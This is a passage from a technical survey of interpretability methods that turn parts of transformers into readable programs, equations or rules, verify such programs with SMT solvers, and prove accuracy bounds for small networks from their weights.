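    A[:, 0] = 1
    return A
```

Such programs fit a substantial share of GPT-2's heads. Heads often attend to the first token when they have nothing useful to copy, so a good fit may be weak evidence of what the model is doing.

### Replacing heads with their programs

To test whether the programs can replace the heads, Hayes and colleagues substituted them in the running models, starting with the heads that the programs fitted best. They measured the effect on perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. They report that replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by an average of "as low as" 16%, so the increase was larger in some cases. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, the models did about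 as well as before with up to 30% to 40% of their heads replaced. Each test used only 200 questions, too few to detect a drop of a few percentage points.

Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method almost completely captures what those heads do, but deleting the heads often worked nearly as well as replacing them. In TinyLlama, deletion and replacement had the same effect on perplexity until about a quarter of the heads had been deleted or replaced. On the multiple-choice questions, the results were nearly indistinguishable up to about a third of the heads in TinyLlama and half in GPT-2. The researchers suspect that the easiest heads to fit are ones the model barely needs.

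The other perplexity results are better evidence for the programs. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them at every level tested, so at least some of the programs direct attention to useful places. The researchers also tried programs of the wrong type, which increased perplexity more than tenfold when only 5% to 10% of the heads were replaced. That comparison is less informative, because copying from the wrong places can do more harm than copying nothing.

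The programs are also doubtful as explanations of individual heads. The best program for a head had been written for a different head in 95.8% of cases for GPT-2 and 99.9% for TinyLlama. The programs Claude wrote for TinyLlama scored 0.28 on average on the heads they were written for, which means more than half of their attention went to the wrong tokens. The method therefore depends less on Claude understanding each head than on trying hundreds of plausible programs and keeping the best. A program chosen this way can still be accurate, but any comments in it describe the head it was written for.

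Even a perfect program would supply only a head's attention weights A_ij, and the neural network would still determine what the head copies. Someone reading the code learns that a verb attends to its subject, but not what information about the subject moves to the verb.

The program also works directly from the text, whereas the real head works from vectors computed by earlier layers. Changing an earlier layer might therefore change the real head's attention but not the program's. Programs that call a grammar parser are also harder to verify, because the parser is usually a trained model itself and a proof would have to cover this second network.

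### Fitting equations to MLP layers

MLP layers take in numbers instead of text, so an equation suits them better than a program about words. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) introduces a software library that records a component's inputs and outputs and searches for short formulas connecting them. The search starts with random formulas, changes them or swaps parts between them, and keeps the most accurate ones at each length. The search time grows exponentially with the number of input variables, so the method works best on components with few inputs. For example, it has recovered force laws from networks trained on simulated particles.

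An MLP layer in a language model has far too many inputs to fit equations to it directly. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, each MLP layer takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536. Tan and colleagues compressed the inputs to the 32 directions along which they varied most and the outputs to 8, then fitted one equation to each of the 8 outputs. They did this for three of the model's 28 layers, which took seven to eight hours on an Apple laptop chip.

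| Version of the three layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.62 |
| Compressed, original MLPs kept | 13.73 |
| Compressed, with fitted equations | 13.76 |
| Input passed straight through | 17.59 |

The equations added only 0.03 to the perplexity, and almost all the increase came from the compression. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that the equations capture what the layers do within the compressed space. But a layer reduced to 8 outputs may have little left to capture. Fixing each layer's output at its average would have been a stricter comparison than passing the input straight through, because passing it through could itself disrupt the model.

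The equations are short, but their variables are mixtures of the network's activity that have no known meaning. The equations also apply only to the compressed model, and nothing limits how far that model can differ from the original on a given input. The main practical gain was that the modified model processed text 8.3% faster.

Tan and colleagues also fitted equations to a whole model's answers. They asked Llama-3.2-1B to add pairs of three-digit numbers and searched for a formula relating the answers to the two numbers, x0 and x1. The search found x0 + x1, but the automatic selection rule, which weighs accuracy against length, selected a longer formula that included a sine and the term 1/(x0 − 70.16). They interpret the extra terms as signs of systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. That may be right, but a search for the best fit can also add odd terms to match a few wrong answers.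 The formula would be badly wrong when x0 is near 70, just outside its declared domain of three-digit numbers, because the reciprocal becomes very large there. Because the formula describes only inputs and outputs, it cannot show whether the model uses a table or a clock.

### Rules that say when a feature is active

A program that uses features as variables needs a rule for when each feature is active. Researchers usually look at text that activates a feature and describe what the examples have in common. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) instead derives rules from the weights of GPT-2's attention heads. These rules cover both where a head attends and what it writes, the part that Hayes and colleagues left as a neural network.

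For each feature in a head's output, two numbers can be calculated from the weights. The first measures how strongly a feature at the current token attracts attention to a feature at an earlier token. The second shows whether copying the earlier feature raises or lowers the output feature. If both numbers are positive, the result is a "skip-gram" rule, under which the output feature is active when the current token follows the earlier one at any distance. For example, one feature is active on "then" if "If" appeared earlier.

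If the earlier token attracts attention but lowers the output feature, the rule describes an absence. One GPT-2 feature is active on the "com" at the end of a web address, but much less so if the word "twitter" appears in the text. As code, this would be:

```python
def url_ending(tokens):
    return (tokens[-1] == "com"
            and "://" in tokens[:-1]
            and "twitter" not in tokens)
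```

Someone looking only at examples that activate the feature would probably miss the last condition, because those examples rarely contain "twitter". Friedman and colleagues confirmed the general effect by adding such distracting words to the start of sentences. The more copies they added, the weaker the feature became. The code is still a simplification, because a distracting word draws attention away gradually instead of switching the feature off. Other features depend on counts, such as one that responds more strongly when "games" appears several times.

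About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most of the features well, though 100 rules is not a short program. The rules worked less well in later layers. The test was also fairly easy, because the rules only had to distinguish the 100 examples on which a feature was strongest from 100 on which it was inactive. It left out the many cases in between, where a program would most likely make mistakes.

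Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, kept the usual method of summarising examples but replaced the English descriptions with a small formal language. It extends regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. A `symbol` matches an exact string, a `lexeme` matches any form of a word, and a `field` matches anything in a category. A feature for times such as "5 p.m." becomes:

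`[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`

A language model wrote these formal descriptions for features in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, and they were about as accurate as English ones. They were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 139 for one English method and 55 for the other. When Boggust and colleagues repeated the process with different examples of the same feature, they got an identical description 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the English methods. In a study with 24 AI experts, participants predicted what would activate a feature at least as well from the formal description as from an English one for 9 of 12 features.

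An ordinary computer program cannot run all of these descriptions, although they look like code. A program can easily check a `symbol`, apart from details such as capitalization, which the language leaves open. A `field` requires a judgement about meaning, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, made that judgement in the experiments. For example, `[:field musician:]` describes a feature that responds to names such as "Taylor Swift", but a reader would also expect the description to match "guitarist". Replacing each category with a fixed list of words would make the description executable and settle such cases, but it would miss any name not on the list. This replacement would be hardest in later layers, where the descriptions rely more on categories and less on particular words.

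## Training networks that convert into code and checking the code

Programs written for parts of an existing language model match those parts only loosely, because ordinary training does not favour computations that are easy to write as code. Researchers can avoid this by restricting the network before training, so that everything it can learn corresponds to a piece of code. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) designed a restricted transformer, which they call a Transformer Program, that converts directly into Python after training. Its design is based on RASP, a language whose operations mirror those of a transformer.

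### A transformer made of named variables

In an ordinary transformer, every layer adds its output to the same vector, so the contributions overlap. A Transformer Program instead gives each variable its own section of the vector. The vector starts with the token and its position, and each attention head or MLP appends one new variable without changing the earlier ones. A later component can read a variable by selecting its section.

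A variable is either categorical, with a fixed list of possible values, or numerical, holding a whole number such as a count. Three kinds of component work on them:

- A categorical attention head copies a value from another position. Its rule pairs each value of one variable at the current position with exactly one value of a variable elsewhere. The head copies from the nearest position that matches, or from the first position if none does.
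- A numerical attention head uses a similar rule but adds up a number from every matching position. If that number is always 1, the head counts the matches.
- An MLP reads two variables and returns a category. With eight possible values for each variable, a table of 64 entries describes it completely.

A final layer scores each possible answer by adding a contribution from every variable, then picks the answer with the highest score. Its weights remain ordinary decimal numbers, so the Python code comes with a table of weights.

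In one simple task, the input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the network must output the number that followed that letter earlier. For `b3c4a3c`, the answer is 4. The extracted program scored 100% on test inputs and amounts to two steps:

```
1. previous = the token one position back
2. answer   = the token at the nearest position
              where previous equals the current token
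```

At the final `c`, the program looks for a position just after a `c` and finds the 4. Huang and colleagues' program for copying strings uses the same rule, but they had to prune the translation of an ordinary transformer to find it. The Python version is longer than these two lines because it lists the matching value for each position and letter separately.

### Sharpening soft choices

Training adjusts a network in small steps, but reading one variable instead of another is an all-or-nothing choice. Friedman and colleagues therefore let the network use a mixture of the options during training. Each option i has a learned score s_i, and its share of the mixture is

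`share of option i = exp(s_i / T) / (sum over all options j of exp(s_j / T))`

where T is a number called the temperature. Suppose a head can read the token, with a score of 2.0, or the position, with a score of 1.7. At a temperature of 3, the shares are 0.52 and 0.48. At 0.3 they are 0.73 and 0.27, and at 0.01 the token's share is almost exactly 1. Training lowers the temperature gradually from 3 to 0.01. It also adds random noise to the scores, so that the network tries different options. At the end, the researchers keep the highest-scoring option for every choice and print the result as Python.

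On five of seven small tasks, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens, the programs got more than 99% of output tokens right. On a standard test of finding names of people, places and organisations in news sentences, a Transformer Program scored 76.1 and a standard transformer 70.5. But Transformer Programs did worse with longer inputs and larger vocabularies. In the hardest setting, they scored more than 50 percentage points below standard transformers.

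Training seems to be the main obstacle. A two-layer Transformer Program can reverse a string by finding its length, subtracting the current position and copying the token at the resulting position. Training from random weights on strings of up to 16 tokens reached only about 24% accuracy. Friedman and colleagues then set the attention rules and the choice of variables by hand and trained the rest, which gave 99.9% accuracy in two of three runs. When they also trained either the variables or the rule of the second attention layer, accuracy was about 40% or less.

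### How a solver checks the code

Suppose a small network has learned to report how many times the first number in a list of three occurs in the list, and converts into this program:

```python
def count_first(x1, x2, x3):
    n = 1
    if x2 == x1:
        n = n + 1
    if x3 == x1:
        n = n + 1
    if n > 2:
        n = 2
    return n
```

The declared domain is every list of three whole numbers from 0 to 5, which makes 216 lists. The specification requires the answer 3 if all three numbers are equal, 2 if exactly one of the others equals the first, and 1 if neither does. To check the program, we give an SMT solver the domain, the program and the opposite of the specification, all written as constraints:

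```
domain:     x1, x2 and x3 are whole numbers from 0 to 5
program:    m2  = 1 if x2 = x1, otherwise 0
            m3  = 1 if x3 = x1, otherwise 0
            n   = 1 + m2 + m3
            out = 2 if n > 2, otherwise n
violation:  (both x2 and x3 equal x1, and out is not 3)
            or (exactly one of them equals x1, and out is not 2)
            or (neither equals x1, and out is not 1)
```

The solver searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. Here it returns "sat" (satisfiable) and an example such as 4, 4, 4. The program returns 2 instead of 3 for this list, so the list is a counterexample.

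Raising the program's limit from 2 to 3 corrects it. Since m2 and m3 can each be 0 or 1, there are four cases, and `out` meets the specification in each one. No values violate the specification, so the solver returns "unsat". The four cases cover all 216 lists, and would also cover lists of arbitrarily large numbers. A solver can also run out of time or return "unknown", and neither result proves whether the program meets the specification.

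Software can write the constraints automatically. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes a translator that turns Python's arithmetic, comparisons and if-statements into constraints for Z3, a widely used SMT solver. The proofs cover only the parts of Python that the translator supports, and only runs that finish without an error. A mistake in the translation can also make the solver's answer wrong. If the solver returns a false counterexample, running the program on it easily exposes the error, but a false "unsat" provides no input to test.

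### A histogram program that could not answer seven

In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 Transformer Programs on nine tasks and used Z3 to search selected programs for errors. They accepted a counterexample only if the Python program also got it wrong.

In the histogram task, the program replaces each number in a list with the number of times it occurs, so 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. The lists contain one to seven numbers from 0 to 5. One program was right on every list in its test sample, but verification found that for a list of seven 4s, it returns 6 at each position instead of 7.

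The code showed why. One attention head counts the 4s and correctly gets seven. The final layer then chooses from a list of answers taken from the training data. No training example had a count of seven, so the list stops at six.

Lee and colleagues ran another model with the same architecture on all 335,922 possible lists and found 42 failures. The model failed on all 6 lists with seven copies of a number, and on 36 of the 216 lists in which the most common number occurs six times. The missing answer does not explain those 36 failures, because six was an available answer. A random sample of 2,000 lists has a more than 75% chance of missing all 42 failures.

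The researchers then retrained the model with many more large counts in the training data. All five retrained models were right on all 335,922 lists, which is as good as a proof for this domain. The result also applies directly to the networks, because the researchers ran the networks themselves, with every choice fixed.

Sorting was harder to repair. Given six copies of 3, one early program returned 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. Adding many lists of repeated numbers to the training data fixed such cases but raised the average number of failures from 11 to 48 out of 19,530 lists. After about 30 exploratory retraining runs, only one model sorted every list correctly.

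### Scoring whole answers

Earlier studies of Transformer Programs reported the share of individual output tokens that were right. A program that answers 31 to 19 + 22 gets credit for the second digit, although the sum is wrong. Lee and colleagues also counted how often the whole answer was right:

| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% |
| Matching two types of bracket | 99.35% | 95.75% |
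| Addition with position hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Ranking numbers by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

These are the best models from the first round of training. For addition and ranking, the token score also counts filler symbols after the answer, so a program can get credit without solving the problem.

Changing the mix of one-digit and two-digit numbers in training, along with other settings, raised the whole-answer score for addition to 76.30%. This improved program makes the error on 19 + 22. A specification of addition requires the whole sum to be right, so a whole-answer score is a better guide to whether a program might be provable. Even a score of 100% on a sample is only a reason to attempt the proof, as the histogram program showed.

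### Accuracy lost in conversion

A network can perform well with soft choices but badly once they become discrete. Partway through training, one addition model got 90.50% of whole answers right, but the program Lee and colleagues extracted from it got 14.16% right. The program's score counted only the answer's digits, while the network's also counted filler symbols, so the difference in scoring should have favoured the program.

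The network had learned to use mixtures of variables. If a head reads 60% of one variable and 40% of another, later layers adapt to that mixture. Keeping only the first variable gives them an input they have not learned to handle, and the errors can build up from layer to layer.

Lowering the temperature further gives the network time to adapt, but the network can also lose the solution it had found. The same addition model ended at 56.12% after 500 passes through the training data. On a variant of the histogram task, all five models exceeded 99.89% while their choices were soft. The final programs scored between 32% and 100%, and only one kept its perfect score.

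Researchers who train networks of logic gates have the same difficulty. Each unit is a mixture of gates such as AND and OR during training, then becomes a single gate at the end. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) points out that choosing the gate with the largest share at each unit may not produce the best network, even if the conversion loses nothing. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reduces the loss from conversion by making the network use one randomly chosen gate per unit throughout training, with the mixture used only to calculate how to adjust the weights. For Transformer Programs, Lee and colleagues tried several published changes to training, with mixed results.

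If engineers run the program instead of the network, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, this loss doesn't invalidate any guarantee, but it can make the program perform much worse than the original network.

### Readable code that did not explain the ranking

In the ranking task, the program must list each distinct number once, starting with the most frequent. Ties go to the number that appeared first. For 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer is 4, 3, 1, but one program returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the mistake in the second place to one attention head, which correctly counts four 4s. The final layer multiplies this count by a different weight for each possible answer:

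| Contribution to the second place | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, 3 would score slightly higher than 4. The count lowers both scores, but it lowers the score for 3 more, so the program repeats the 4.

The researchers also trained slightly larger models on more data with many more ties. One of the programs returned 4, 1, 1 for the same list. It counted the 3s correctly, but the count lowered the score for 3 and raised the score for 1. In both programs, a reader can check that the counting line is right but has to look at the table of weights to see how the count affects the answer.

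Each program has more than 2,000 lines and 96 attention heads and MLPs. Lee and colleagues could explain particular mistakes, but they did not work out how either program ranks numbers. The programs add up many small pieces of evidence for each answer, rather than counting each number, sorting the counts and breaking ties as a person might expect. Even the retrained histogram program does more than return its count. For seven copies of 4, it also adds the seven counts together to get 49, and the weight on this total changes the answer from six to seven.

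Friedman and colleagues had already seen this in a sorting program of about 300 lines. One attention head attends to a 1 when filling the early positions and to a 4 when filling most of the later ones, which gives a useful hint about the order but is not a sorting algorithm. In *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues reproduced the experiments and found the same program hard to follow.

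The restrictions that make conversion possible also make some algorithms awkward to write. An attention rule can test whether two values match but cannot directly test whether one position comes before another, which a ranking program must do to break ties. Lee and colleagues wrote a correct ranking program by hand, but it needs a lookup table whose size grows roughly as N^V, where N is the length of the input and V is the number of different values.

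Code that only approximates the network can be shorter and easier to read. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) produce such code in *Weights to Code*. They train a similar network whose variables are ordinary numbers, then check whether each attention head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest of the recent numbers. They leave out heads that fit neither pattern, because these did not affect the final programs in their tests. They then fit a short formula to each MLP, which normally has only two inputs.

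### The cost of checking longer inputs

A solver must account for every part of a program that could affect the answer. For the histogram variant, Z3 took about 100 minutes to rule out errors on lists of six numbers, and had not finished with lists of seven after eight hours. Lee and colleagues instead ran the program on all 279,936 lists of seven numbers and found no errors. Direct testing was more practical at this size, although a solver should have the advantage on domains too large to test. They caution that they checked only one program with one way of writing the constraints, so other checks could take more or less time.

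The specification can also be incomplete. For ranking, the specification given to the solver required every distinct number to appear in order of decreasing frequency but left the order of ties undefined, so a program that broke ties wrongly could still pass.

### Proofs for inputs of any length

All of these checks set a maximum length for the input. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, developed a method that can prove properties for inputs of any finite length. It works on programs in C-RASP, the dialect of RASP that counts earlier positions and compares the counts. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether square brackets match:

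```
opens    = number of "[" so far
closes   = number of "]" so far
error    = closes > opens
errors   = number of positions so far with an error
balanced = (errors = 0) and (opens = closes)
```

The program accepts a string if `balanced` is true at the end. It keeps a record of earlier errors, so it correctly rejects a string that closes a bracket before opening one. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted could accept such a string.

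Jiang and colleagues translate the program into Lustre, a language for control software that processes a stream of data. Each count becomes a running total that depends only on the previous total and the current symbol. They then run the model checker Kind2, which uses SMT solvers to try to prove that a property holds at every step of the program.

Induction can prove that two programs agree on strings of every length. For example, suppose two programs should accept a string of a's and b's only if it contains no b. One checks that the number of b's is 0, and the other checks that the number of a's equals the string's length. They always agree if the numbers of a's and b's add up to the length. This is true after the first symbol, and it stays true because each further symbol adds 1 to the length and to exactly one of the counts. A solver can check both of these claims without knowing how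 long the string is.

The proof depends on the fact about the sum. Without it, the solver could start from an impossible situation, such as four a's and one b in a string of length three. Both programs reject in this situation, but if the next symbol is a b, the length becomes four and the second program accepts. The solver would then report a disagreement that can never happen. Finding a suitable fact can be difficult, and no method can decide in general even whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one string.

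Jiang and colleagues used the checker, Kind2, to test whether two programs accept exactly the same strings, or whether one accepts only strings that the other accepts. In their main experiment, a search program looked for a small program equivalent to a reference program. Kind2 either proved that the two were equivalent or returned a string on which they differed, which the search added to its examples. The search found a program proven equivalent to the reference for 15 of 18 languages within a 300-second limit. Checking took a total of 10 to 91 seconds per language. For matching brackets, searching from examples alone had produced a program that was 99.5% accurate on test strings. With Kind2's counterexamples, the search found a fully correct program after 21 rounds.

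In a second experiment, the program had to fit a set of examples and accept only strings allowed by a looser specification. This succeeded for 11 of the 18 languages.

These proofs are useful only if the reference programs are correct. The reference program printed for "at least as many a's as b's" has the comparison backwards. It accepts a string if the number of a's is less than or equal to the number of b's, so it would reject "aab". This may be a misprint, but if the checker used that version, it would correctly prove that a new program was equivalent to the wrong rule.

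The search produced these programs without using a trained transformer. It changed one line at a time and kept changes that fitted the examples better or made the program simpler, occasionally accepting a worse one to avoid getting stuck. The proofs therefore establish what the code does, but there is no network to compare it with. Huang and colleagues proved that some programs decompiled from transformers have equivalents in C-RASP, which suggests a way to connect the two approaches, although the gap between each network and its decompiled program would remain.

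## Proving a bound on the network's own accuracy

Researchers can prove an accuracy bound directly from the network's weights, using the interpretation only to shorten the proof. They then don't have to trust an extracted program or prove a limit on how far it differs from the network.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on how often small transformers correctly find the largest number in a list. They worked out how the networks do this, then used that knowledge in the proofs. A mistake in the interpretation can weaken such a bound but cannot make it false.

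### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

Each input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible lists. The transformer has one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. At the last position, it scores each of the 64 possible answers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting weights, each on less than 2.5% of the possible lists. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all lists.

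The trained networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. For the list 50, 12, 47, 48, about 90% of the attention goes to 50, 8% to 48, 2% to 47 and almost none to 12. The head raises the score of each number it attends to, so 50 ends up with the highest score. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this rarely matters because it affects the answer only when all four numbers are that small.

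The order of the numbers also has a slight effect on attention, and removing that effect left the average accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.93%. The last number in the list has a small additional effect on the scores through a direct path that bypasses the head.

### The form of the theorem

Each theorem has the form

`average over all inputs t of score(M(t)) ≥ b`

where M is the network and b is the certified bound. The score here is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average is the accuracy. Any other measure of performance would also fit, as long as someone can define it precisely.

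The proof uses a program, C, that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that, for every network with this architecture, this number is never more than the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues wrote the argument once for each version of C, then ran C on each of the 151 networks. A complete proof for one network consists of the argument and a record of the run. The record is much longer than the argument, so the number of operations in the run is a good measure of the proof's length.

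Gross and colleagues looked for programs between two extremes. One extreme is a program that always returns 0, which meets the requirement but gives a useless bound. The other runs the network on all 16,777,216 lists, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 operations.

The theorem does not strictly apply to the running network, because the proof treats the weights and calculations as exact real numbers, whereas a computer rounds them. The researchers expect that existing methods can bound the effect of rounding, but left this for later work.

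### Assuming the worst about unexplained parts

Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as worst-case ablations. They replace the parts of the network they have not explained with the values that would lower accuracy the most, rather than with zeros or averages.

Suppose the explained parts of a network put the right answer 10 points ahead of a wrong one. If the other parts can change each score by at most 3 points, then in the worst case they lower the right answer by 3 and raise the wrong one by 3. The right answer still leads by 4, so it is certain to beat the wrong one. If the other parts can change each score by up to 6 points, the worst case puts the wrong answer 2 points ahead. The proof must then count the input as a failure, even if the network gets it right.

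A certified accuracy of 95% therefore means that the network is proven right on 95% of inputs and may be right or wrong on the rest.

### Three proofs of different lengths

The second proof considers only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To see why these are enough, ignore the order of the list and compare the right answer with one particular wrong answer. For the list 50, 12, 47, 48, the wrong answer's lead has the same sign as a sum with one term for each number:

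`T(50) + T(12) + T(47) + T(48)`

For a given last number, each term depends only on the number in brackets and the two answers being compared. Suppose the terms are −20, 1, 5 and 3, which add up to −11. The terms for the simpler list 50, 12, 12, 48 add up to −15, and those for 50, 47, 47, 48 add up to −7. The sum for the original list is halfway between these two, so if the wrong answer loses on both simpler lists, it also loses on the original list.

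The proof accounts for order by assuming the most damaging arrangement of each set of numbers. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It takes about four million times fewer operations than checking every list.

The sub-cubic proof avoids going through every combination of three numbers by relying on the fact that numbers well below the largest receive little attention. For such a number, the proof uses the most damaging contribution that any sufficiently small number could make, rather than looking up what the head copies from that particular number. If one of the numbers is too close to the largest, the proof counts the list as a failure.

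| Proof | Average certified accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2^47 |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2^25 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2^21 |

For an average network, the cubic proof cannot settle about 790,000 lists, although the network is wrong on only about 13,000. That would be a poor result for a claim that something never happens, but the proof still shows that the network is right on each of the other roughly 16 million lists, without running it on them one by one.

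The saving is much greater for longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 10^21 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and certified an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### The "mean+diff" trick

Short proofs lose accuracy partly because they combine worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose the right answer's lead is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and we want its smallest possible value but can afford to check only two variables at a time. Let f be 10 when y is 1 and 0 when y is 2, whatever the value of x. Let g have these values:

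| | z = 1 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | −9 | −7 |
| y = 2 | 1 | 3 |

The smallest possible lead is 1, which occurs both for y = 1 (10 − 9) and for y = 2 (0 + 1). If we minimise f and g separately, we get 0 − 9 = −9, which no input can produce because it combines the value of f for y = 2 with a value of g for y = 1.

We split g into its average over z and the difference from that average. The averages are −8 for y = 1 and 2 for y = 2, and the differences are all −1 or 1. Adding the averages to f gives 2 for both values of y. Adding the worst difference, −1, then gives a bound of 1, which is the true minimum.

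The bound is not always exact, but the error is small if g varies little with z. The interpretation helps by showing which quantities barely depend on which numbers. In the sub-cubic proof, the trick raised the average certified accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Compact proofs are also a strict test of an explanation. An explanation that captures how the network works should let us prove the same bound in fewer steps, or a tighter bound in the same number of steps.

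Gross and colleagues also measured how much each proof leaves unexplained, by counting the numbers someone would still have to look up. Brute force treats the network as a table with 64 scores for each of 16,777,216 lists, or about 2^30 numbers. The cubic proof leaves about 2^14 and the sub-cubic proof about 2^13. Among 102 versions of the proof, those that left fewer numbers unexplained tended to be shorter.

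The bounds also depended on how accurate the interpretation was. Some of the shorter proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. This was closer to true in some of the 151 networks than in others, and the bounds were tighter in those networks. The researchers could not find a way to bound the copying step efficiently without multiplying out its matrices. They think this is partly because they know that the head copies numbers but not how its smaller matrices combine to do it.

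Proofs have to be judged on both their length and the tightness of their bounds, because the shortest proofs generally gave the weakest bounds. A simpler description leaves out more of the network, and the proof has to assume the worst case for whatever is missing.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) used criteria from the philosophy of science to compare compact proofs with clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis. They consider compact proofs promising because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity and can test explanations found by other methods.

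### How small errors become useless bounds

The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying several matrices. Gross and colleagues could replace the product with a much simpler matrix and weaken the bound only slightly. When they instead simplified each matrix before multiplying, the individual errors were again small. But they had no explanation of how the errors combine, so the proof had to assume the worst combination. The assumed error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and made the bound useless.

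As an invented example, suppose a network has 1,000 unexplained parts, and each can change the right answer's lead by up to 0.1. If they all lower it by 0.1, the lead falls by 100. If each raises or lowers it by 0.1 at random, the total change is typically about 3. A lead of 10 would be safe if the changes were random, but a proof has to allow for a loss of 100 unless someone can show that the parts can't all lower the lead at once.

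Extra layers make the problem worse because each one receives the errors of those before it. If every layer could at most double an incoming error, ten layers could turn an error of 0.01 into one of about 10. Hadad and colleagues' certified circuits have a similar problem, since the verifier's bounds also loosen from layer to layer. Errors in real networks usually grow far less than in the worst case, but to use this in a proof, we would have to show why it must be true.

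In a one-layer network without an MLP, researchers can avoid some of the buildup of error by multiplying the matrices out and simplifying the result. They can't do this across the layers of a deeper network, because nonlinear steps separate the matrices. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability tools would not be enough to make compact proofs work on large models.

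### Networks that combine rearrangements

Later studies extended the method to networks with a nonlinear layer. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects. Given two of the 120 possible rearrangements, the network must identify the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in succession.

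Two earlier teams had published different explanations of such networks. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed. In one common circuit, the network represents the objects as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and each rearrangement moves these points onto one another. Each neuron in the hidden layer corresponds to a pair of points. If a network followed this pattern perfectly, the right answer would outscore the others by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so checking one pair would be enough.

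Real networks follow it only approximately. The proof therefore has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the pattern exactly.
2. Calculate the right answer's lead in the idealised network.
3. For each pair of inputs, calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this difference.

The third step supplies the kind of limit that Huang and colleagues' decompiled programs lack.

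The method took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair, and its advantage should grow for larger sets of rearrangements. It certified an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but for about half, the bound was close to 0%. The researchers inspected these failures and found real gaps in the explanation. Many of the networks did not follow the proposed pattern. Some, for example, had no neurons for certain pairs of points.

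Wu and colleagues also built a proof from one of the earlier explanations, which says that each neuron treats certain groups of rearrangements alike. The proof certified 0% accuracy for every network. The explanation's observations about individual neurons were correct, but it did not specify how the neurons combine, so they had to assume the worst case. They acknowledge that they may also have made the proof more pessimistic than necessary.

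The original experiments altered parts of a network, and their results fitted the earlier explanation and did not expose the gap. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on a network to which the explanation could not apply, and the results again seemed to support it. A tight bound is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than a successful experiment of this kind, though a useless bound is only weak evidence against one.

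### An MLP layer that approximates an integral

MLP layers make short proofs particularly hard, because the nonlinear step prevents researchers from multiplying the matrices before and after it into one. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the MLP in small transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described this layer's inputs and outputs, and had run it on every possible pair of numbers to confirm what happened in between.

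The network represents numbers as angles, as on a clock. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron responds to a wave with its own starting angle φ, and that the neuron's effect on the output follows a wave with twice that starting angle. The starting angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is then like adding up thin rectangles under a curve, the usual way to approximate an integral. The integral has an exact solution:

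`∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))`

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, k sets the frequency of the wave, and φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b, up to a multiple of 59, which is the right answer. The network uses several frequencies, and the right answer is the value of c that makes the right-hand side largest for all of them.

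The approximation error is easy to bound because the curve's slope is never more than 2, so a thin rectangle stays close to the curve. If a rectangle of width w takes its height from the curve at the rectangle's centre, its error is at most w²/2. A hundred equal rectangles around the circle would have a total error of at most about 0.2, while the integral peaks at 2/3. The same reasoning applies to the less regular rectangles in a trained network.

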